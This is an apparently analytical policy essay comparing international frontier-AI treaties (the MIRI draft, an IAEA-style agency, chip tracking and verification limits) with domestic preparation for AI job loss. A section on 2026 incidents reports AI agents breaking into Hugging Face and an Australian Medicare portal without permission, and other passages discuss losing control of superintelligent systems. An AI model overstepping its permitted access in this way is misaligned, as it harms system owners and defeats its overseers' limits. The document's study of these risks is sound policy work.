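# International governance of frontier AI or domestic preparation for job loss: where states should put their effort

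## The two policies and why governments weigh them against each other

Governments face two large tasks over artificial intelligence (AI). One is to agree with other states on limits for the most capable systems, because an accident or attack involving one could do harm far outside the country where it was built. The other is to prepare workers and public budgets at home for job losses from AI. Both need ministers' attention and legislators' time, and governments have little of either to spare.

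On 4 December 2026 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, asked the United States Congress to take on both tasks. His *My open letter to Congress about AI* proposes seven steps for the first 100 days of the Congress that sits from January 2027. He thinks it is misleading to expect AI to change society the way personal computers and the internet did, and he predicts that it will soon be substantially better than people at most tasks. In the step on work, he wants AI companies to provide data on where their products assist workers and where they replace them, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill Gates Warns 'Many Jobs Will Disappear, Some Permanently'*. He also wants Congress to pay for retraining and to change tax law to favour employment over automation. He grants that AI's effect on employment is still small, but he warns that Congress will act "too late" if it waits for the effect to grow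 (quoted in Marsano, 2026, *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*). He cites as precedents the public works of the Great Depression, the G.I. Bill that educated veterans after the Second World War, and the trillions of dollars that Washington spent during the COVID pandemic.

The international request is shorter. In *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*, Fried (2026) reports that Gates calls for cooperation on AI's cyber and biological risks, including with China, and wants progress by the time President Trump hosts the 2027 summit of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies. None of the seven steps in Marsano's list is an international agreement. This may be partly because they are addressed to Congress, which writes budgets and tax law and does not conduct summits. Financial Express' *US vs China AI race enters new phase* recounts that in August 2026 Gates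 had proposed an international body for AI safety that would draw on nuclear inspections and aviation safety. But in his essay of the same month, quoted in Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), he wrote that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide, then added, "However, I don't think that's going to happen."

### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, June 2025) gave GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4 as examples of models whose reasoning would have seemed incomprehensible two years earlier. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so a treaty that listed frontier models by name would be out of date before most parliaments could ratify it.

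International governance covers the treaties, joint bodies and understandings by which states limit or oversee how anyone builds and uses frontier AI. One such treaty is the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which the United States signed in autumn 2024. In July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a joint body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with a seat in Shanghai. Understandings can be much less substantial, such as the one President Biden reached with President Xi Jinping on limiting the role of AI in decisions about nuclear weapons, which Kraus (2025) mentions in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*.

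Adjustment policy is the set of benefits, insurance, training, job rules and taxes that a state uses to prepare for job loss. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes two examples from Gates's August 2026 essay. The first is a "token tax" on AI use, measured in tokens (the small units of text or other data that a model processes). It would make replacing a person more expensive and raise money for people who still lose their jobs. The second, labeled "Human Reserved", would forbid employers to give certain jobs to AI.

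Verification is finding out whether a party keeps its commitments. Enforcement is penalizing or stopping a violation once it is found. Verification often exists without enforcement. For example, leading AI companies agreed to report on how they follow the G7's voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. This gives outsiders some information, but the companies report on themselves and face no penalty under the code for violating it. The European Union's data protection law provides both verification and enforcement, since regulators can investigate companies and fine them. The largest fines have reached about 1.3 billion dollars.

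Partial governance means rules that bind only some states or developers, or only some dangerous activities. Most existing governance is partial. The United States sought to exempt private companies, which build its frontier models, from the Council of Europe treaty. The Biden–Xi understanding covered a single activity. Gates also proposes partial governance, since he asks for cooperation with China on cyberattacks and biological weapons but not on the general pace of development.

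### Who pays and who gains

The two policies differ most in who benefits. Gates argues for a global body on the grounds that countries with good institutions of their own "will still be exposed to risks that cross borders" (quoted in Washington Examiner's *Bill Gates calls for creation of global body*). If an engineered pathogen spreads or an AI system escapes its developer's control, careful countries suffer along with careless ones. Economists call safety from such an event a public good, because no state can be excluded from it and one state's benefit leaves no less for the others. States are therefore tempted to free ride, which means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any themselves.

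Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten states each host a frontier developer. A state that holds back loses 5 units through slower growth and a lost lead, and lowers the expected damage from a catastrophe by 1 unit in each of the ten states. If it holds back alone, it loses 5 and gains 1. If all ten hold back, each loses 5 and gains 10, for a net gain of 5. But a state that carries on while the other nine hold back gains 9 and loses nothing. Each government therefore prefers that the others sign an agreement while it stays out. The same problem arises whenever b < c < nb, where n is the number of states, c is what a state loses by holding back, and b is what each state gains when one state holds back.

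Verification and enforcement can remove the incentive to leave the agreement. A party that leaves saves c and loses b, a net gain of 4 in the example. If violators face a penalty p with probability q, leaving is no longer worthwhile once q times p exceeds that gain. If inspectors would catch half of all violations, the penalty has to be above 8. If they would catch one in ten, it has to be above 40, and if they would catch none, no penalty is large enough. The other parties can supply the penalty without a court or an army if they would respond to a breach by ending their own restraint. The fear of losing that restraint may keep everyone in, and the agreement is then self-enforcing because each party does better to keep it than to leave.

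Real states are far less alike than these ten. A very large country might have so much to lose from a catastrophe that restraint is worthwhile even if it acts alone. But the obvious candidates, the United States and China, host leading developers and see each other as rivals, so they would also give up a lot by holding back. A country with no frontier developer has nothing to restrain, so it free rides unless it contributes in another way, such as by providing money or inspectors or by setting conditions on access to its market.

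Adjustment policy is simpler. If France retrains a clerk who lost their job to an AI system, the clerk and the French treasury gain whether or not Germany does the same. The French government needs a budget and a parliamentary majority but not another country's agreement, so its main worry is whether the programme works.

Taxes are an exception. Kraus describes a February 2025 executive order in which President Trump planned tariffs and other countermeasures against foreign digital services taxes and similar measures that harm American technology companies. A foreign token tax on American models might well meet the same response. The two policies would then compete for the same bargaining power. A government that needs American agreement on safety may have to give up a tax meant to help its displaced workers, or give up the agreement to keep the tax.

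Otherwise the two policies compete mainly for the attention of the head of government and the time of the legislature, where seven steps in 100 days is already a crowded programme. Labour ministries run retraining and foreign ministries run negotiations, and an arms control specialist could do little to help in a job centre. The policies can also help each other. Asianet Newsable's *Bill Gates Urges US Congress to Prioritize AI Action and Safety* quotes Gates as saying that problems including job disruption would be much easier to prevent if the technology advanced more slowly. An agreement that slowed frontier AI would give workers and tax authorities more years to adjust, so a state that cares only about jobs still has some reason to want one. Domestic preparation does less for the goals of an agreement, because retraining workers does not protect anyone from a pathogen.

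### What governments put first, 2023 to 2026

Safety was at the top of the agenda for a time after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In November 2023 the United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which produced the Bletchley Declaration, and Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test advanced models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments. That autumn the United States announced a network of government testing institutes, whose members included Australia, France and the European Union. The G7 had also begun talks in 2023, under Japan's presidency, called the Hiroshima AI Process. The resulting code of conduct asks developers to test for biological threats and to evaluate whether a model could copy itself.

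The Paris summit of February 2025 departed from the earlier summits. France called it the AI Action Summit, and it ended with twelve-figure investments in AI, while the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech there. Britain then renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and was also told to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. India called the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit, so only the first of the four summits had "safety" in its name.

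G7 leaders made the same turn at their June 2025 summit in Alberta, where they issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity that, by Kraus's count, never uses the word "safety". They promised to meet AI's demand for energy and to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt the technology. Shamir and Khullar also report a "GovAI Grand Challenge" to speed up its use in government. When G7 technology ministers met in Montréal in December 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios urged them to remove regulatory obstacles to AI. Fox News' *White House official presses allies to free AI from innovation-killing regulations* reports that he also conceded that complete deregulation would not earn the public trust that wide adoption needs.

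Governments shifted their attention to growth and away from both international governance and adjustment policy. A plan to help firms adopt AI faster may bring job losses forward. The G7 had come closer to the subject of job losses in 2024, when its ministers issued an action plan for "human-centered" adoption of AI at work that repeatedly noted the risks. A year later, the leaders' statement still mentioned concern about "disruption and exclusion", but its main initiatives were about adoption. The record of these years is therefore poor evidence that states gave up safety in order to look after workers.

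Kraus attributes the shift mainly to the change of administration in Washington, alongside competition with China, industry lobbying and the growing profits of AI companies. But he also points out that France changed its position before Trump's election. In late 2023, some 18 months after proposing that the EU's AI Act cover general-purpose models, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised 105 million euros, and one of its co-founders, a former French minister, warned that heavy compliance costs could kill the company. Lobbying by much richer firms probably played a part too. Still, the episode fits the logic of free riding rather well, because France had more to lose from restraint once it had a developer of its own.

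How much the summits achieved is open to dispute. AI100, a long-running Stanford University project that assesses AI's effects on society, published a report on 10 November 2026. According to Коммерсантъ's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), which cites the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri, the report found that the talks since Bletchley had brought no progress, that the declarations have no legal or normative force, and that rules against the main risks are possible only if the United States and China cooperate, though both treat AI as a contest they must win. This summary is second-hand, and "no progress" seems too strong. Kraus lists work that went on through 2025: joint testing by several of the national institutes, a first AI dialogue between Britain and China, and the International AI Safety Report, which Britain supports. Nearly all of it, though,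 is research, testing or conversation, which demands little of states and does not require developers to hold back. Trump and Xi took up the subject in 2026, and whether they went further is a separate question.

### Three questions for the cases

To compare the two policies case by case, one has to ask the same things of each.

1. What can the policy achieve if it works? For adjustment policy, researchers can count who found a new job and at what wage. For international governance the hoped-for result is a catastrophe that does not happen, and nobody can observe directly how likely it was. A comparison therefore sets a measurable and perhaps modest benefit against one that could be enormous or close to nothing.

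2. What does the policy depend on? An agreement on frontier AI needs the consent of the states where the developers are, some means of verification, and a reason to comply. Support for workers needs revenue and competent offices, and it needs to arrive in time, which turns on how fast jobs disappear. The evidence on that is still unsettled.

3. What is left of the policy when others do not cooperate? Suppose that ten developers each run a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. The combined chance is about 9.6 per cent, and rules that made nine of them perfectly safe would bring it down to 1 per cent. If dangerous work then moved to the tenth developer and raised its risk to 5 per cent, the rules would still have removed nearly half of the danger. But if the tenth had been the reckless one from the start, with a risk of 8 per cent against 0.1 per cent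 for each of the others, the same rules would lower the total only from 8.8 to 8 per cent. The worth of partial governance thus depends on who stays outside and on what they do there. Adjustment policy keeps most of its value without foreign cooperation, except where the money for it comes from a tax that companies can escape by moving their business abroad.

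## Proposed treaties to limit frontier AI and what enforcing them would take

Supporters of putting an international agreement first argue that a government that reacts late to job loss can still pay benefits, retrain people and change its taxes, although the delay costs money and leaves some people worse off. But if people lose control of an AI system more capable than they are, they may not get a second chance, and wage insurance would not help anyone the system killed or stripped of power. A careful state also cannot protect itself alone, because the harm crosses borders.

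Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley make this case at length in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a draft treaty. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They doubt that developers could give such a system acceptable goals, because training adjusts billions of numbers automatically and nobody can read the resulting goals from those numbers or set them by hand. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up.

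Advocates of a treaty often argue from a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task. Most respondents therefore put the chance lower, and the survey measures their opinions rather than the risk itself.

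Even if the risk of losing control is 10 per cent, a benefit scheme still helps in the other 90 per cent of cases, so its uselessness after a loss of control does not settle which policy should take priority. The stronger reason to prioritise a treaty is the size of the loss, together with the hope that diplomacy can make it less likely. Suppose that a serious diplomatic effort has a 2 per cent chance of producing a treaty that works, and that such a treaty would halve the risk from 10 to 5 per cent. The effort then lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which for 8 billion people comes to 8 million expected lives saved. Very few policies could match that. But if nobody can enforce the treaty, the 2 per cent chance falls towards zero, and the expected benefit falls with it, so the argument depends mostly on enforcement.

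### What the incidents of 2026 show

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by acting on computers themselves) got into two real systems without permission: Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. These incidents make one step of the argument easier to believe, namely that agents sometimes act outside the limits people set for them and that the barriers around them can fail. The owners of an affected system may have had no say in how the agent was tested or deployed.

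The incidents are weak evidence about extinction. Breaking into a computer system is far easier than holding power against governments trying to take it back, and people can usually repair the damage once they discover an intrusion. An agent may also overstep because it pursues an assigned task too persistently. The remedy is better containment and testing, which a government can require of its own companies without a treaty. An agent that kept working against its operators after they tried to stop it would be much stronger evidence.

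Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues for an international ban on superintelligence in a June 2026 essay for Persuasion. He cites Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company withheld from wide release in April because of its skill at cyberattacks, and quotes the head of US Cyber Command as confirming that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. If that account is right, it is good evidence of what a model can do but little evidence about whether its operators would lose control of it. It supports rules against misuse at least as well as it supports a ban.

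### The MIRI draft

Parties to the MIRI draft would promise not to develop superintelligence or let anyone else do so on their territory. Because nobody knows how much training would produce superintelligence, the draft sets limits well below the current frontier, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. A run above 10²² needs approval beforehand. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so no company could legally repeat even that run. Companies could keep running most existing models, which is meant to preserve much of the economic benefit.

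Article V would give states 120 days to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the drafters' calculation, 16 H100s at full capacity need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to be exempt could exceed the main cap only very slowly. Under Article VI, inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. Articles VIII and IX would restrict research into better training methods and better chips.

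The United States and China would run the regime through an Executive Council, with a technical body beneath it. They would be the council's only founding members. For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would hand over its code and data for review, and American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve in writing. If one state suspected a secret project in another, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have 24 hours to open the site, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

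A state accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then demand closer monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, Article XII allows a party to take "Protective Actions" against anyone developing superintelligence, including states that never signed. These actions can include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

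The council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a challenge inspection on its own soil or a ruling against itself. To compensate, the treaty relies on both countries' intelligence services and allows Protective Actions without the council's prior consent. The final sanction between the two founders is therefore an attack by one nuclear-armed state on the other's data centres. The state attacked has promised in advance not to retaliate, but I doubt many defence ministries would count on that promise. The threat could still deter, as any threat of war can, but the treaty text would add little.

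Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They propose building up to the agreement through hotlines between Washington and Beijing, chip tracking and shared information on the locations of large data centres, all of which would be useful even without the full treaty.

### A model taken from nuclear institutions

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a milder arrangement that would pair an agency with a treaty, as nuclear governance does. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets safeguards for civilian nuclear facilities and inspects them, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids its parties to export nuclear material to states that do not meet those safeguards.

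Governments would start with national rules requiring companies to report training runs above about 10²⁶ FLOP and, later, to get approval for them. An International AI Agency would turn these rules into common standards and check that states apply them. It would also help more countries share in the technology, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. Inspections would expand gradually. The agency's staff would first check whether companies had published what they promised, then use remote cryptographic checks of what chips are doing, and only later visit data centres, where they might inspect only randomly chosen racks to protect trade secrets. The IAEA took thirteen years to arrive at its own model agreement on inspections.

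A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would set the penalty. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant, and would resume exports once the state complied. Enforcement would not require a court or military force. The essential suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a handful of governments could operate the agreement. Because new chips outclass old ones within a few years, a state could not simply stockpile them before breaking the rules.

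Belfield's plan would let a company train ever larger models as long as it passed the assessments, so anyone who shares MIRI's view of the danger will find it inadequate. The penalty would also put the least pressure on the United States, which designs most of the chips and hosts leading developers. China would probably not join at first, and Belfield concedes that it might see the plan as hostile. He wrote in September 2024, when he could expect the governments' new safety institutes to grow into an international agency, but the retreat of 2025 removed much of that foundation.

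Critics had already objected to the comparison with the IAEA, arguing that governments do not agree about the danger of AI as they did about nuclear weapons, and that software is intangible. Belfield answers the first objection by saying that official tests of new models will supply evidence of the danger. He answers the second by saying that a finished model may be intangible, but training one takes huge, expensive buildings full of scarce chips. The second answer is stronger, though it holds only as long as training requires such large buildings.

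### Tracking, guarding and finding the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines whether inspectors can keep control of the hardware. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip on which most AI runs.) The paper compares eight proposals, including MIRI's, and starts from the rule that wherever someone has enough computing power to break an agreement, that power must be under control. Inspectors therefore have to keep new chips from escaping their control, find undeclared existing chips, and prevent violations in the facilities they already monitor.

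The supply of new chips looks controllable for now. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines used to produce the most advanced chips. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Exporters would by default refuse to ship outside the regime, and any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop production. In the worst case, governments could halt all production. China's own supply chain, which already makes some notable AI chips, complicates this. A secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but it would become feasible if much simpler chips were enough to break the rules.

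Inspectors at declared facilities would use tamper-proof cameras and measure power use and network traffic. They could also rerun some of the operator's declared computations to check whether the results match. Slow cables between chips would help, because training with 2025 methods needs far faster links than running a finished model does. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be enough, but they largely assume it rather than demonstrate it, and they do not address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Cutting the power would also fail if the host government sent soldiers to restore it.

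Finding undeclared chips is the hardest of these tasks. Miotti's claim that satellites easily track the footprint of data centres is right for the giant ones. But as facilities get smaller, they soon look like ordinary buildings, as figures from Koopmanschap and Barten show.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Continuous power use | Cooling equipment | How it looks from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Odd for a building of its size |
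| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | Like a 12-metre container with ordinary cooling |

Koopmanschap and Barten base their detection limit of about 10,000 H100-equivalents largely on one open-source program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but the limit also depends on nobody trying to hide a facility. If someone does, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

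Sales records help, but they do not account for every chip. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Even when the owner is known, the building may not be. Epoch AI had located facilities housing only 15 per cent of the total, though it was looking only for large ones.

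The MIRI draft requires states to declare every cluster above 16 H100s, but satellites cannot detect clusters smaller than about 600 times that size. On the draft's assumptions about chip speed, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in about 28 hours. In a year it could perform around 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the threshold Belfield used for frontier models in 2024. Inspectors would therefore depend on informants, purchase records and intercepted messages to find clusters that are too small for satellites to detect but large enough for a violation to matter.

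The treaty would still be of some use even if a secret cluster of 10,000 chips could escape detection. A state building one would have to hide the chip purchases, the power supply and the staff, and a single defector could reveal all of it. Secrecy would also slow the work. But anyone who calls such a treaty verifiable should state the smallest cluster that verification could detect.

### The enforcement breaking point

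The amount of computing power that matters also changes over time. Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the level of computing power at which a policy stops solving the problem it was meant to solve. For satellite searches, this is near 10,000 H100-equivalents. Tracking chips from the factory has no clear breaking point, because inspectors follow each chip individually, though the cost rises as more small owners come to matter.

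Better algorithms push violations down towards these breaking points. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold each year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that training a dangerous model today takes 100,000 H100-equivalents running for several months. If the requirement shrinks by a factor r each year, the number of years until N chips suffice is

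t = ln(100,000 / N) / ln(r).

With r = 3, a cluster of 10,000 chips, the size at which satellite searches start to fail, would be enough after 2.1 years. The number needed would fall to 1,000 after 4.2 years, 100 after 6.3 years, and after 8 years to the 16 chips that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. A violator could act sooner by using a tenth of the chips for ten times as long.

This is the basis of the objection that any such treaty would soon be obsolete. Miotti accepts the premise and concludes that governments must act while monitoring is still possible. MIRI's draft treaty lets the head of the technical body lower the caps immediately in an emergency for 30 days, after which the change needs the council's agreement. In theory, a lower cap keeps up with better algorithms, but it also requires inspectors to look for smaller clusters, which they cannot find beyond the breaking point.

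The drafters therefore want to slow algorithmic progress by banning research that would make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines whether anyone could verify compliance with such a ban. It cites a study which found that developers needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents for around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. But researchers need much more computing power to test whether an idea still works in a large model, which makes them easier to catch at that stage.

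People are easier to watch than small computing clusters, because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. Scher lists 28 mechanisms, most of them aimed at these people and their employers. They include rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, sting operations, and auditors stationed full-time inside AI companies, as American regulators station inspectors at nuclear power plants. Some of the mechanisms are not ready for use. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut total frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

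If he is even roughly right, the ban matters more than satellite monitoring. At the upper figure of 10 per cent, and if progress slows in proportion to effort, the computation needed would fall by only about 10 per cent a year. The hypothetical 100,000-chip project would then take some 21 years to shrink to 10,000 chips, instead of two. But progress might not slow so evenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. A similar invention by a few people with a rack of chips would wipe out many of the years the ban had gained.

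The complaint of vagueness also applies most strongly to the ban. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which nobody could test safely. The definition matters less because the draft treats any unauthorised development above its numerical limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, and a court can apply a numerical limit. Nobody has a similar limit for research. The draft permits work on specific applications such as drug discovery and forbids work that would significantly raise general capabilities, but a better training method found in a drug laboratory may do both. The draft leaves a division of the technical body to set the boundary. Scher treats what to ban as outside his scope, but he expects that penalties could include prison. Researchers would be right to want the boundary set before they accepted such penalties.

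Such a treaty would also require states to monitor scientists, and governments could abuse that power. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence in the hands of a company or a state would concentrate power far more. That may be true, but it doesn't protect scientists in countries that already jail their critics, where the safeguards they suggest (narrow authority, oversight by several states and transparency) are weakest.

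Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute, but their caps differ widely. MIRI's is 10²⁴ FLOP, another is 10²⁵, and two, including one that Miotti co-wrote, are 10²⁷. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the thousandfold gap between the lowest and highest caps amounts to more than six years of algorithmic progress. Proponents of these caps share a fear and a method, but they are far from agreeing on how much training compute is dangerous.

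MIRI's draft treaty, published in November 2025, concentrates on training because, as of August 2025, its drafters did not think that existing models could do much to advance AI research simply by running. By June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of that research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. If so, a treaty would have to control what existing models do as well as the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues concede that this would take more invasive measures and that it is unclear how hard the monitoring would be. I think this is the most serious form of the objection that the draft is out of date, because lowering the cap on training would not answer it.

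### What the limits are for and when they end

Governments could agree on a limit and still disagree about its purpose. One might fear AI that nobody controls, another an engineered pandemic or the collapse of nuclear deterrence, and a third mass unemployment. They could sign without resolving this disagreement, but it would emerge as soon as somebody proposed lifting the limit. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks what should count as success. He reviewed the exit clauses of earlier arms control and environmental agreements and found that none defines when the agreement has achieved its purpose. The clauses mostly cover parties that want to leave early.

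Finke thinks that a good condition for relaxing the limits should above all track the actual danger. It should also leave states enough freedom that they do not cheat, be easy to verify, and have some precedent. These aims conflict. Anyone can verify that five years have passed, but that doesn't show that AI has become safe. Governments could count AI accidents, but a lack of accidents under strict limits is little evidence that larger models are safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage an incident. Progress in safety research tracks the danger most closely, but it is hard to agree on a test for it. In one trial Finke describes, paid testers spent 3,000 hours on an AI system without finding a method that got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days.

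Finke therefore recommends postponing the question. The limits would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took four months, because he thinks signatories need to be able to respond if an outsider starts to build one.

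The MIRI draft has no end date. A state that leaves must give twelve months' notice and, before leaving, either hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. It would still be exposed to Protective Actions afterwards. The two designs differ most when the parties disagree: MIRI's limits stay, and either the United States or China can block a change, while Finke's lapse unless the parties agree to extend them. The government most eager to resume development can therefore wait for Finke's deadline. This makes Finke's version easier to sign and, I suspect, easier to wait out. A developer that expected the limits to lapse could spend the five years buying land and preparing its next model.

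Finke wants the conditions for relaxing the limits to cover severe social disruption as well as rogue AI and misuse, and suggests that each signatory might have to submit a plan for problems such as rapid job displacement. Scher and colleagues likewise include unemployment among the problems that leaders may want to solve before they lift the restrictions. If a treaty included such a condition, a government that neglected its workers would delay the return of frontier development for everyone, so other states would have a reason to care how well it ran its employment services.

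## What earlier treaties achieved where enforcement was weak

Neither the MIRI draft nor Belfield's plan has a convincing way to hold the United States to its promises, so any agreement on frontier AI in the next few years would probably have weak enforcement. States have signed many treaties with weak enforcement, and the results give some idea of what one on AI could achieve.

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest evidence. The team looked for every quantitative study of the effects of treaties among more than two countries, and found 224 in a search of 24,096 records, according to its leader, Steven Hoffman, in *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* (Democracy Without Borders). The team then pooled the 82 higher-quality studies. Because these measured things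 as different as child labour and trade flows, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (the usual measure of how uncertain an estimate is). Chance alone would rarely produce a score above about 2.

Only treaties on trade and finance had measurable success, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security did not. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, with more child labour and worse human rights practices among the states that joined. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit because breaking them has so few consequences.

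The team also compared four treaty features: a complaints procedure, oversight, transparency, and enforcement such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that without it, new treaties in those other areas are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort". If that holds for AI, governments should expect little from the G7's voluntary code of conduct.

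The review has several limits. A Z-statistic measures how clearly an effect differs from zero, not how large it is. A treaty that cuts pollution by 4 per cent with a standard error of 1 scores 4, while one that cuts it by 40 per cent with a standard error of 30 scores only 1.3. Economists have decades of annual trade data for most countries, which makes even a modest effect easier to detect, whereas a treaty against a rare disaster gives researchers very little to count. If nearly every state joins a treaty, few outsiders are left for comparison. Poirier and Hoffman say that many of the treaties without measurable effects either failed or have not had enough rigorous study, so the lack of a measurable effect does not by itself show that a treaty failed.

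Governments accept sanctions clauses mostly in treaties they already want to work, so some of the apparent benefit of enforcement may come from that commitment rather than from the sanctions themselves.

### Why a treaty with many members tends to ask little

In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) works out how many states can sustain an agreement without an outside enforcer. His reasoning applies to the ten states in the earlier example, where a state that holds back gives up 5 units and each of the ten, including itself, gains 1. That agreement seemed to need only the threat that if any state left, the others would end their restraint.

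But suppose one state does leave. The other nine still gain 4 each by holding back and would gain nothing if they carried out the threat, and the state that left knows this. The threat becomes believable only when the treaty is down to six members, each gaining 1. If one of those six left, the other five would gain nothing from continuing, so they would lose nothing by stopping. The treaty therefore settles at six members, while the four states outside gain 6 each.

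In general, the number of members is the smallest whole number greater than c/b, where c is the cost of holding back and b is the benefit to each state. The table keeps c at 5 and varies b.

| Benefit to each state when one holds back | Members out of ten | Total gain under the treaty | Total gain if all ten held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 6 | 30 | 50 |
| 2 | 3 | 45 | 150 |

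All ten states join only when there is almost nothing to gain. As the stakes rise, restraint becomes worthwhile for a smaller group of members, so more states can safely stay out. A government that insists on every country joining will therefore usually get terms that change little. Consistent with this, Poirier and Hoffman found that treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have smaller effects, perhaps because diplomats who need consensus weaken the text until nobody objects.

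The model does not rule out effective treaties. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* cites the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which had only four members, as a success. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) presents a later model in which a small coalition can grow large over time if its members cooperate only in part. The paper also finds a trade-off between narrow, deep agreements that last and broad, shallow ones that don't.

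Barrett assumes that all states are identical and that nobody can exclude outsiders from the benefits. The second assumption fails for trade, where a country can withdraw a tariff cut from one cheat and keep it for everyone else. This may be why trade treaties did so well in Hoffman's review. Preventing an AI catastrophe would benefit every country, including outsiders, but a government can refuse to sell chips to a particular country.

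### What high compliance proves

The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes were more optimistic about weak treaties. In the early 1990s they pointed out that states mostly keep their agreements even though they are rarely punished for breaking them. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, to governments that lack the money or staff to comply, and to social or economic changes beyond a government's control. Such states need technical help and clearer treaty text, and sanctions would do no good. They also expected transparency to deter the few states that cheat deliberately, because a breach is worth less if others will probably discover it.

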